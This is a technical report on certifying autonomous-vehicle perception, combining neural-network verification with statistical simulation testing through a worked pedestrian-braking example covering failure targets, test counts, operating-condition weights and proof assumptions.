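# Combining formal proofs with simulation testing to certify autonomous-vehicle perception

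## Perception, proof and testing: the background

Perception is the part of a self-driving car's software that turns sensor readings into a description of what is around the car, where it is and how it is moving. The rest of the software uses that description to plan, so if a pedestrian is missing from it, the car will not brake. A manufacturer that wants approval for such a car has to show that such failures are rare enough. One way is to run the software through many simulated encounters and count the failures, which gives a statistical bound on the failure rate. Another is to prove mathematically that a certain failure cannot occur for any input in some stated set. Proofs cover only some of the situations a car meets on the road, so in practice testing has to cover the rest. The question throughout this report is how much testing a partial proof saves, and in which weather.

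### From the sensors to the brakes

According to *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), driving software usually has four modules. Sensing collects data, perception interprets it, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control carries out the plan through the steering and brakes. The cycle repeats several times a second.

The sensors complement each other. Cameras record colour and lettering, so they can tell a red light from a green one. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to measure the shape and distance of objects. Radar measures velocity and, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), still works through the heavy rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view.

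Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb. A neural network (a function with up to billions of numerical parameters, which engineers fit to examples instead of writing by hand) processes the camera image, draws a rectangle called a bounding box around the person, and labels it "pedestrian" with a confidence score. Other detectors pick out a cluster of lidar points and a radar return in the same direction. The software then has to identify all of these as one person. The racing car in *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) carries three lidars, seven cameras and four radars. Each type of sensor has its own detection method, and a fusion module uses the sensors' calibration to match their detections. If one sensor fails, the system can keep tracking objects with the others, but inconsistent sensors can produce wrong matches.

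A tracker then links the detections from one moment to the next and estimates each object's position and velocity, and a prediction step extrapolates where the object will go. The result is a list of objects with numbers attached, and the reasoning from there is close to school physics. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives a made-up log entry in which a car travelling at 14.5 metres per second is 20.9 metres from an object and closing at 7.3 metres per second. At that closing speed, the car would reach the object in just under three seconds. The planner should request braking, and the controller should apply the brakes. In the log, a safety monitor wrongly lets the car continue.

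That monitor had a detected object as input. If the detector misses the pedestrian altogether, the system has no track or prediction that would trigger braking. Stratil and colleagues consider this propagation of errors a main weakness of the modular design.

Some companies have moved away from this design toward end-to-end systems, in which one network, trained on the whole task, maps sensor data directly to a driving plan. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) contrasts Waymo's several sensors with Tesla's camera-only, end-to-end approach, although Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that people exaggerate the difference. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in between, with a large model trained end to end that still outputs explicit objects and a separate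 layer that checks each proposed trajectory. The explicit objects matter a great deal for certification because without them nobody can check whether perception was right, only whether the car drove well. The pedestrian example used from here on assumes a car that has an object list.

### A component with no specification

Engineers check ordinary software against a specification. For example, a sorting routine should return the same items in ascending order. This requirement is easy to write in mathematics, and a proof can then establish that the code satisfies it. A pedestrian detector would need a specification of which arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian, but nobody can write one. Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that if we could, "we probably would not need a neural network anymore".

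Attempts to define "pedestrian" for a perception system have failed. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) starts with the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which taken literally excludes somebody in a wheelchair. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" includes wheelchair users but still doesn't describe a person in terms of pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers a definition by parts (legs, arms, a torso, a head) and points out that each part is as hard to specify as the whole.

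The training data instead serves as the specification, which *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls implicit and mathematically imprecise. Engineers use these networks precisely because they work without an explicit specification, as *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) also notes, so the lack of one is not an oversight that better engineering would correct.

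Narrower properties can be written down. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) formalises the requirement that any object a detector classifies as a pedestrian in a 30-metre cone ahead must keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. This requirement is precise and checkable, but it applies only to objects the network has already classified as pedestrians, so failing to detect a person does not violate it. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) gets closer to the real concern by requiring the predicted box to contain the labelled box. However, this can be checked only on annotated images and not on new images from future drives, which have no labels.

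Another approach is to specify the allowed error in a physical quantity. In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) observe that it is unrealistic to define lane markings by pixel colour but easy to require that the estimated distance to the lane centre be within some margin of the true distance. The true distance isn't in the image, however, so a tool that analyses only the network can't check this requirement, even if it is useful in a proof about the steering.

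### Demands, conditions and weights

The missing specification also changes what a failed test means. Wiesbrock (2026) notes in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that when a network labels a cat as a dog, there is no faulty line of code to find and repair. Some mistakes will always remain, so the useful question is how often they occur relative to the total number of cases.

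Reliability engineers count demands, which are occasions when a function must work. The idea suits equipment that rarely has to act, such as the protection system of a nuclear power plant. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) put protection functions in autonomous vehicles in the same class. For pedestrian braking, a demand is one encounter with a pedestrian in the car's path, even if the encounter lasts for dozens of camera frames.

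The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer means the car to drive itself: types of road, weather, light, speed. It marks a boundary and nothing more. Two cities could share an ODD that includes snow, one with snow all winter and the other with a single snowy day a year. The operational profile supplies what the boundary leaves out, namely the probability with which each kind of demand occurs in real use. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe an ODD as an operational profile with the distribution left unspecified. The share of demands that falls in one condition is that condition's weight. If condition *i* has weight *wᵢ* and the function fails there with probability *pᵢ*, the overall probability of failure per demand is

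*p* = *w₁p₁* + *w₂p₂* + … + *wₙpₙ*.

Wiesbrock illustrates what happens when testers ignore the weights, using a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Two competent testers evaluate it. One uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy; the other uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and at that ratio the accuracy is 90.7%. Neither tester would have found this figure without reweighting the results.

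### What a test reports and what a proof covers

In a simulation test, the car's software runs in a virtual world. The simulator generates sensor data, and the software responds with steering and braking commands. In a closed-loop test, those commands change what happens next, whereas in a replayed recording the other traffic doesn't react to the car. The result directly covers only the inputs in that run. Extending it to untested encounters requires a simulator that resembles the road closely enough and a statistical argument. That argument requires test cases to occur with the same probabilities as in real operation, a condition that *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) states explicitly.

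In formal verification, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and a condition on the output. A tool then either proves that the condition holds for every input in the set or, in the definition given by *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026), returns a counterexample. Some practical tools can also stop without an answer.

A toy network from Bollig's lecture notes is small enough to work through by hand. It takes two numbers, passes them through three neurons and returns something close to the larger one. In two tests, it returns 3.049 for (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), so both errors are below 0.05. The error is made up of straight-line pieces, so its extremes over all pairs of numbers between 0 and 10 must lie at the corners of those pieces. Checking those few corners proves, for infinitely many inputs, that the output never differs from the larger number by more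 than 0.853. The error reaches this maximum at (10, 0), far from both tested pairs. The proof doesn't cover negative numbers, and for (−5, −5) the network returns 0.07 instead of a number close to −5.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, carried out the same exercise on a driving task, with small networks that steer a simulated car at 20 miles per hour. They captured the road from identical camera positions in clear conditions, in fog, at night and under low sun. They then blended each clear image with its matching image in every proportion from 0 (clear) to 1 (the full condition), which produced a set that a verifier can handle. Their method, bound propagation, takes a range of inputs and computes a range that the network's output cannot leave. One network was trained only on clear images. Its sustained steering error on the city road was 0.37 times what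 the lane allowed at full low sun, but 1.87 times at a blend of 0.60. An engineer who calculated the error only at the captured condition would have cleared this network. Driving also revealed the problem, since the car left its lane on every lap. The corresponding figures for fog are 0.69 and 1.01, and the second is too close to the limit to be strong evidence.

The chosen set can include combinations that no single drive in the simulator could produce, and it can leave out weather that the simulator can draw. A network trained on all four conditions drove the city road cleanly in fog and at night but was not certified for either. The set let fog density vary arbitrarily from one camera position to the next, and the steering error exceeded the limit at some of these unrealizable combinations. The study left out rain because the simulator draws it with a random element that changes over time,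 which no blend of two still images can represent. The certificates for the other conditions are therefore no evidence about rain.

*Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper et al., 2022) describes a trade-off between coverage and realism. A proof can cover a whole domain, but it usually concerns a single property and rests on assumptions that need checking by other means. Physical tests are realistic but cover only the situations tested. Simulation lies between the two. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever et al., 2022) adds that neither road tests nor simulated tests can cover every situation in even a small operational design domain (ODD).

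A safety case brings the evidence together in a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its stated use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations built its June 2026 rules for driverless cars around a safety case. A certificate from a verifier is one item of evidence in a safety case. When verification researchers call a network "certified", they mean that a calculated bound stayed under a threshold, not that a regulator has approved the network.

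### The running example

The later sections use a pedestrian-braking function as their example. It comprises the whole chain from sensors to brakes, operating when a person is in the car's path, and it fails if the car does not brake in time. Braking hard when nobody is in the path is also dangerous, but it happens when there is no demand, so a claim of this kind doesn't count it and a safety case would have to address it separately.

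The failure target, written *p\**, is at most 1 failure in 10,000 encounters, or 0.0001 per demand. The confidence is 95%. That means a function that misses the target should have no more than a 5% chance of getting through the tests (this accepted risk is written α, so here α = 0.05). The number of tests this takes follows from those two figures. The operational profile divides the encounters among five conditions:

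| Condition | Weight | Encounters in an average 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 8,000 |
| Clear night | 12% | 1,200 |
| Rain | 6% | 600 |
| Snow | 1.5% | 150 |
| Fog | 0.5% | 50 |

All of these numbers are illustrative rather than measured. A real operator would have to estimate the weights for its own streets by counting encounters rather than hours of driving. If fewer people walk in a snowstorm, snow's share of encounters will be smaller than its share of winter driving hours.

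Later sections also assume that somebody has proved the function correct for clear day and for no other condition. Clear day, with 80% of the encounters, is then the proved region, and the other four conditions form the unproved region, where the claim rests on tests. This assumption only illustrates the arithmetic. Ghalan and colleagues' largest network had about 100,000 neurons and only steered, while perception networks can have billions of parameters. According to Mitra and colleagues, that size rules out formal verification for most realistic state-of-the-art networks.

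## Choosing a failure target and counting the tests it needs

The running example allows at most 1 failure in 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian. Somebody has to argue for that figure, usually by comparing it with a risk that people already accept, because no formula supplies it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of possible arguments from ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards that arise when a driving system works as designed but can't handle the situation. A developer can argue, for instance, that the system prevents more harm than it causes, or that it is at least as safe as comparable systems already on the road.

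The standard's worked example concerns an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason, causing the car behind to hit the vehicle. Dividing the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions gives the average distance between such collisions under human drivers, and needless braking must be rarer than these collisions. A safety factor can tighten the limit. The limit could arguably also be loosened, since not every failure does harm. If one missed braking in five injured somebody, a limit of one injury in 50,000 encounters would permit one missed braking in 10,000 encounters.

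### The failure-free count

Suppose the function fails with probability *p* in each encounter, independently of the others. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A function exactly at the target therefore passes them all with probability (1 − *p\**)ⁿ, and any worse function has a smaller chance. The assessor wants this chance to be no larger than the accepted risk α:

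(1 − *p\**)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p\**), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

*n* ≥ ln α / ln(1 − *p\**).

For α = 0.05 and *p\** = 0.0001, the right-hand side is 29,955.8, so the function has to pass 29,956 tests without a failure. When *p\** is small, ln(1 − *p\**) is almost exactly −*p\**, and ln 0.05 is about −3. The count at 95% confidence is therefore about 3/*p\**, and a target ten times stricter takes about ten times as many tests.

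Raising the confidence level adds fewer tests than tightening the failure target. The example needs about 46,000 tests at 99% confidence and about 11,100 at 67%, the level ISO 21448 uses in its illustration. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, note that the car industry sometimes settles for 50% on vehicle components, which would mean about 6,900 tests.

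The formula limits the public's risk from a bad function but gives the developer of a good one little protection against failing the test. A function exactly at the target failure rate has a 5% chance of passing. At half that rate the chance is 22%, and at a tenth of it the chance is about three in four. To have an even chance of passing, a function needs a failure rate 4.3 times lower than the target.

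### When a test fails

An assessor can plan for a few failures instead of none. The chance of seeing at most *k* failures in *n* tests is a sum of binomial probabilities, and *n* must be large enough to keep that sum below α for a function at the target. For the running example this gives:

| Failures allowed | Tests at 95% confidence | As a multiple of 1/*p\** | How much better than the target for an even chance of passing |
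|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 3.0 | 4.3 times |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 4.7 | 2.8 times |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 6.3 | 2.4 times |
| 5 | about 105,100 | 10.5 | 1.9 times |

Allowing one failure requires about 17,500 more tests, and allowing a second requires about another 15,500. Allowing failures makes the test less likely to reject a function that is good but not superb.

The assessor has to choose a row before the first test, because starting with the top row and moving down one after each failure makes a bad function more likely to pass. A function exactly at the target has a 5% chance of passing the first 29,956 tests. If the assessor responds to a single failure by extending the run to 47,400, the total chance of passing rises to 7.6%, and with one more extension to 9.4%. Betschinske and colleagues rule out such extensions for this reason. Sequential tests allow a decision after every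 result, but they need stopping rules designed for that purpose.

Repairing the fault and carrying on is worse. Suppose the function fails on test 20,000, the engineers retrain the network, and the new version passes the remaining 9,956 tests. A function whose failure rate is exactly at the target would pass that many tests in a row 37% of the time. The old version's passes don't count as evidence for the new one, because retraining can change a network's response to any image, including images it used to handle correctly.

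In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) used conservative Bayesian inference to work out how far evidence from an old version can support a claim about its update. In their example, 69 million miles without a fatality were enough to support a claim about the old version. An assessor who is certain that the update is no worse can transfer the claim without further driving. An assessor who is 99% certain needs about 19 million fatality-free miles from the new version, and one who is 80% certain needs about 170 million.

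So the count goes back to zero after a repair, and the tests should be new ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes this practice for nuclear protection systems, where testing resumes with a fresh sequence of demands. Engineers will have made sure that the repaired function passes the case it failed, so that case is no longer a random sample. Even with new tests, the 5% risk applies to each attempt. A developer who submits ten bad versions, each exactly at the limit, has a 40% chance that at least one passes. The record should therefore include every attempt.

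### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that a function that misses its target has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the function meets its target.

Suppose developers submit 100 braking functions, of which 90 have a failure rate just above the target and 10 have a failure rate one-tenth of the target. On average, about 4.5 of the bad functions pass by luck, and 7.4 of the good ones pass. More than a third of the passing functions are therefore bad, even though each passed at 95% confidence. If most of the submitted functions had been good, a function that passed would be much more likely to be good.

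To state the probability that a function meets its target, an assessor has to say what they believed before the tests. Bayesian statistics expresses this belief as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. With a flat prior, which treats all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the two calculations agree to within a single test. This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because a flat prior implies a 50% chance that the function misses more than half of all pedestrians, which nobody believes about a car that is ready for certification.

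The confidence figure also doesn't account for errors outside the calculation. It stays at 95% even if the simulator renders rain badly or the operational profile understates night driving.

### Miles, hours, encounters and frames

The formula works for any unit, provided that each trial fails with the same probability and independently of the rest. Miles suit deaths and crashes because governments already publish those per mile. For pedestrian braking, miles and hours are poor units because most of them include no pedestrian in the car's path and so don't test the function. A video frame is too small a unit because missing a person in one frame rarely matters if the system detects them in the next, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they aren't independent trials. The encounter is the natural unit because the function either brakes in time or doesn't.

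Targets often arrive per mile, however. The conversion is

failures per mile = encounters per mile × failures per encounter.

Suppose a regulator accepts one failure to brake per 10 million miles, and the car meets a pedestrian in its path once every 1,000 miles. Ten million miles then contain 10,000 encounters, so the target is one failure per 10,000 encounters, as in the running example. A road test would take about 30 million miles, which would contain about 30,000 encounters. A simulator can run those encounters without the driving in between.

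The saving depends on the encounter rate, which is also an estimate. Betschinske and colleagues describe how to divide the accepted risk between the two parts. If the encounter rate carries a risk α₁ of being too low and the failure test a risk α₂, the combined confidence is at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). Suppose a fleet logs 100 encounters in 100,000 miles. The best estimate is one encounter per 1,000 miles, but at 97.5% confidence the true rate could be as high as 1.22 per 1,000 miles. Using that upper figure, and leaving 2.5% for the failure test, raises the number of tests needed from 29,956 to about 44,900. Longer logs would reduce that number. The logs also have to come from a car that drives similarly, since a car that slows down near schools will have fewer people end up in its path.

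### The mileage studies

The best-known calculations used miles, and they made testing look impractical. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock used the failure-free formula to calculate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. They also asked how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their death rate to within 20%. That estimate requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

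German figures from the same period lead to similar distances. On motorways, where driving is safest, there was one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres on average. Showing that a self-driving car matches human drivers there, with a test that allows five fatal accidents, would take about ten times that distance, or 6.62 billion kilometres, as in the last row of the table above. A car about twice as safe as human drivers would have roughly an even chance of passing. Across all German roads, human drivers had fatal accidents more often, one per 210 million kilometres on average, so the test would be shorter, at about 2.1 billion kilometres.

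These numbers are now partly out of date. Even at the time, Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars could cover in six weeks what 100 cars cover in 12 years, though a developer would have to deploy them first. IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers, gives Waymo's driverless mileage for 2024 as 20.9 million in Phoenix, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5.03 million in Los Angeles, and by 2026 the company's total had passed 200 million. The 275 million miles are within reach, but Waymo's total combines many versions of the software and comes from cities where it almost never snows. Crashes are common enough that Waymo's cars can already be compared directly with human drivers. TechSpot reports that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers in those three cities and slightly more often in Austin, where they had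 driven much less.

### Ways to cut the requirement

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to shorten the road test, with emergency braking as their example:

| Approach | Their verdict |
|---|---|
| Turn a limit on harm into a limit on failures | Ready to use, but wrong if analysts neglect dependencies between the factors |
| Split the failure rate into a trigger rate and a failure probability per trigger | Mathematically clear; no established way to adjust probabilities estimated on an earlier system |
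| Test redundant channels separately | Works only if the channels share no causes of failure, or the statistics account for them; rarely practical for a whole braking function |
| Accept lower confidence | Easy, but a major threat to validity without a good reason |
| Sequential testing | Useful mainly because testing can continue after a failure; seldom shortens a failure-free test |
| Bayesian statistics | No saving by itself; no standard way to turn expert knowledge or old data into a prior |
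| Drive the routes where failures are likeliest, then correct the bias | Still hypothetical for road tests; importance sampling might supply the correction |
| Extrapolate from near misses to collisions | Very promising, but sensitive to how the analyst measures a near miss |
| Replay old recordings through new software | Fine for software changes; no published method for carrying recordings over to new sensors |
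| Test selected scenarios, on a track or in simulation | Widely accepted, but without agreed coverage thresholds or a proven saving |

They conclude that none of these approaches can fully replace road driving. They name the second approach and the extrapolation from near misses as research priorities, partly because both show engineers what leads the system to fail. The running example uses the second approach to count encounters and the last to simulate them. None of the ten approaches uses a formal proof to reduce the number of tests needed.

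### Tests that resemble each other

A simulator can easily run 29,956 encounters, but it is harder to meet the condition that they be independent. Video frames from the same drive are not independent tests. If the network misses a person in a dark coat in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next, because the coat, the light and the background are the same. A drive without such a person produces thousands of passes that don't test whether the network can detect one. At 30 frames a second, 29,956 frames amount to less than 17 minutes of video, which is too little driving to certify the network. Whole encounters can also be related, for example when a car meets ten pedestrians during one snowstorm.

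Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, describe this with a model that adds one number to the failure probability *p*: the probability *λ* that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of passing *n* tests in a row becomes

(1 − *p*) × (1 − (1 − *λ*)*p*/(1 − *p*))ⁿ⁻¹.

If *λ* equals *p*, a failure doesn't make the next test more likely to fail, and the expression reduces to (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *λ* is larger, failures cluster between long runs without failures, and a bad function can easily pass because all its tests fall within one such run. A function exactly at the target has a 5% chance of passing 29,956 tests if *λ* = *p*, 22% if *λ* = 0.5, and 74% if *λ* = 0.9. Getting back to 5% would take about 60,000 tests with *λ* = 0.5 and 300,000 with *λ* = 0.9. With *λ* = 1, the function passes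 with probability 0.9999 however many tests the assessor runs.

An assessor seldom knows *λ*, and a small doubt about it can greatly weaken the failure bound. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives an example with 100,000 passed tests. If the tests are independent, they support a failure probability below 0.000047 at 99% confidence. If the assessor grants a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to 0.1. This is a deliberate worst case, which assumes the most damaging correlation that the assessor's stated beliefs allow. The effect is much smaller for software simple enough to have no faults at all, but a perception network isn't that simple.

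Independence is a reasonable assumption when demands are rare and both the software and its surroundings return to a neutral state between them. A simulator can come close to this by restarting the software for every encounter and drawing a new street, new weather and a new pedestrian from the operational profile. A thousand variations on one recorded street scene would not be independent tests.

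Salako and Zhao conclude that confidence in the target can first rise and then fall as tests keep passing without a failure. This happens when the assessor has some doubt that the tests are independent and rules out perfect software. A longer run without failures makes it more plausible that the tests were too easy or that the scoring program is missing failures. More passes cannot rule out either problem, so the assessor has to check the test generator and the scoring program separately.

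## Dividing the operating conditions and stating the assumptions

A simulator needs a numerical operational profile to draw encounters from, and a proof needs an exact description of the situations it covers. To produce both, engineers first divide the operating conditions into parts. They list the relevant attributes, set boundaries that instruments can measure, estimate each condition's weight in the profile and decide which conditions to cover with proofs.

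### Attributes and boundaries

ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a vocabulary for listing the operating conditions under three headings. Scenery is everything that doesn't move, such as lanes, junctions and the road surface. Environmental conditions include weather, particles in the air, light and wireless connectivity. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) writes each limit as an attribute, a comparison and a value, so that it is either true or false at any time and place. For example, a system restricted to motorways without pedestrians, at speeds below 60 km/h, needs three statements: road type = motorway, pedestrian present = false, speed < 60 km/h.

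Under the British forerunner of ISO 34503, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a developer who permits rainfall without further detail has to handle every kind of rainfall in the taxonomy. Words such as "heavy" also need numerical thresholds. For automated valet parking, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) defines rain as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour, and snow as heavy when visibility drops below 500 metres. Its fog grades range from visibility of 1,610 metres or more to under 60 metres, and it classes outdoor light of about 108 lux or more as sunlight.

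With limits like these, "clear day" in the running example could mean that no rain or snow is falling, visibility is at least 1,610 metres and outdoor light is at least 108 lux. Any other encounter belongs to the first condition that applies: snow if snow is falling, rain if rain is falling, fog if visibility is below 1,610 metres, and clear night otherwise. Every encounter then belongs to exactly one condition. A very dark, dry afternoon counts as night. This is deliberate, because an encounter wrongly placed inside the proved region would have no evidence at all, while one wrongly placed outside it would only lead to some extra tests.

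Engineers can also learn boundaries from simulation. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance trained a decision tree on simulated runs to find the combinations of light, fog, sun angle, speed and rain in which the parking system stayed safe. Somebody needs to review the learned rules because they can contradict each other. In the published rules, a car at 60 km/h in dry weather can satisfy one rule that places it inside its permitted conditions and another that places it outside.

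### How finely to divide

Wiesbrock suggests dividing the operating conditions until the system is about equally likely to fail anywhere within a part. Coarser divisions can hide a weakness, as Herd, Kelly and Trapp found in *CUBICS* (2026) when they tested an object detector on 10,000 road images. Their method, situation-aware performance estimation, keeps a separate record for each combination of conditions. If the detector finds *r* people and misses *s*, the estimated detection rate is (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *s* + 2), and the uncertainty, 2/(*r* + *s* + 2), shrinks as evidence accumulates.

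| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall figure looks precise but does not show the low detection rate in fog. That rate is based on only 22 people, but if they are treated as independent cases, its 95% range is roughly 8% to 45%, well below the rate in clear daylight. The detection rates count every labelled person in every image, including distant and half-hidden ones, so they are not failure rates for braking. When Herd and colleagues recombined the situations, weighted by how often they occurred, the estimate was still 0.653, but the uncertainty was 21 times larger.

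Dividing the conditions further soon leaves too few tests for each combination. Ten attributes with three values each produce 59,049 combinations, almost twice as many as the 29,956 tests in the running example. The detector was tested on only one truck on a foggy night, and it missed that truck. Engineers therefore have to merge combinations they expect to behave alike, and Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical models for this.

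Attributes other than weather and light also matter. Wiesbrock imagines a train that is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly the permitted rate. This system would pass a pooled target, which applies to all demands taken together, but fail a per-condition target, which each group or condition has to meet by itself.

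### Estimating the weights

Weights can be estimated by counting encounters in fleet logs, but the estimates are imprecise for rare conditions. At the example's weights, a log of 1,000 encounters would contain about five in fog, and a count of five is compatible with a true weight from 0.16% to 1.2%. With 50 in a log of 10,000, the range narrows to between 0.37% and 0.66%. The real uncertainty is larger because foggy encounters cluster on a few mornings. The log is also biased if the car's own perception system records the encounters, because it omits pedestrians the system failed to detect, and such failures are more likely in fog and snow. People or a separate system should therefore label at least a sample of the recordings.

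Combinations of attributes are harder still, because the attributes depend on each other. Herd and colleagues multiply the frequencies of weather and time of day, which treats them as independent, although fog often forms around dawn. Wiesbrock models such dependencies with a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probabilities of one attribute depend on the values of others, as the number of pedestrians may depend on whether it is raining. Engineers normally have to fill in a table of conditional probabilities for every attribute and revise many of the tables after each change. With Wiesbrock's method, they provide only the overall frequency of each value and a formula for each dependency, and an algorithm computes the tables. The worked example is a driverless train, with tracks, signals, crossings and weather.

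The completed network generates random test cases in the right proportions, and Wiesbrock attaches two stopping rules. The first sets the number of tests needed to measure the failure rate to within a chosen margin; the system passes if its measured rate plus that margin is below the target. The second applies when the developer expects a failure rate *p* below the target *p\**. The number of tests is then

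*n* ≥ (*z*₁√(*p*(1 − *p*)) + *z*₂√(*p\**(1 − *p\**)))² / (*p\** − *p*)²,

where *z*₁ reflects the accepted risk of rejecting a function as good as expected, and *z*₂ the risk of accepting one that only just misses the target. Both equal 1.645 for a risk of 5%. If the braking function's true failure rate is half the target, the rule requires about 315,000 tests and permits about 22 failures. That is more than ten times the failure-free count, but the function would pass 95% of the time instead of 22%. Neither rule is specific to Bayesian networks. The network's contribution is a supply of correctly weighted random tests.

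Wrong weights can change whether the same car passes or fails. If a share *δ* of the encounters moves from condition *a* to condition *b*, the overall failure probability changes by *δ*(*p_b* − *p_a*). Suppose the function fails once in 1,000 encounters in snow and once in 20,000 elsewhere. With snow at 1.5% of encounters, the overall rate is 0.000064, below the target of 0.0001. In a city where snow makes up 15%, the rate is 0.00019, almost twice the target. Errors in the weights matter most between conditions with very different failure rates, so the weights of snow and fog need the most care, even though they are the smallest. A cautious assessor can set these two weights at the upper end of their plausible ranges and reduce the weight of clear day to match.

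### Assumptions that the requirements left out

The running example assumes a proof for clear day because that condition has most of the weight. The proof will also depend on assumptions unrelated to weather, and engineers may discover some of them only when they attempt the proof.

Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, used KeYmaera X, a tool for proving properties of systems that combine continuous motion with software decisions. They studied a feature that drives a car within its lane at up to 100 km/h. Their initial requirement was that the software always request an acceleration that avoids a collision with any object in front. In their design, a main controller proposes an acceleration. A simple safety controller accepts it if the car could still stop in time afterwards, and otherwise brakes as hard as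 possible. To prove that this works, they had to add four conditions that the requirement had not mentioned:

- The main controller keeps its requests within fixed limits.
- The software that reports obstacles does so while the car still has room to stop, which means at a distance of at least *v*²/(2*b*) for speed *v* and maximum braking *b*.
- The car follows each acceleration request exactly.
- The car never rolls backwards, which excludes steep, slippery roads.

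The second condition matters most for pedestrians. With maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 19 metres at 50 km/h and 77 metres at 100 km/h. The proof therefore does not cover a person who steps out from behind a van 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, even in good weather. If a tenth of clear-day encounters were like this, excluding them would reduce the proof's weight from 80% to 72%. The third condition is never quite true, because real brakes are subject to delays and disturbances. Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge this and note that modelling such effects makes the proof harder.

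A convenient assumption can also conceal a mistake. One version of the safety controller used a formula for the car's position at the end of each control cycle. If the car would brake to a halt partway through a cycle, the controller could approve a request that took the car past the stopping point. The researchers found the error because their model allowed a cycle to end at any moment up to its maximum length. If they had fixed every cycle at the maximum, they could have proved the faulty formula correct.

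### Four kinds of assumption

*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) lists three sources of assumptions: the vehicle's dynamics, its perception and its environment. Splitting perception into the sensor and the network helps, because engineers check them differently.

| Kind | Example for pedestrian braking | Check before release | Check on the road |
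|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | No rain, snow or fog; the pedestrian comes into view before the car's stopping distance | Compare the limits with recorded encounters | Rain sensor, light meter, visibility estimate from lidar |
| Sensor | The lens is clean, and image noise and camera angle stay within the range used in the proof | Measure a sample of cameras, including old ones | Detect blocked lenses; compare camera and lidar positions |
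| Network as deployed | The car runs the same network as the one in the proof, with the same image processing and arithmetic | Run identical images through both and compare the outputs | Verify the file's digital fingerprint at start-up |
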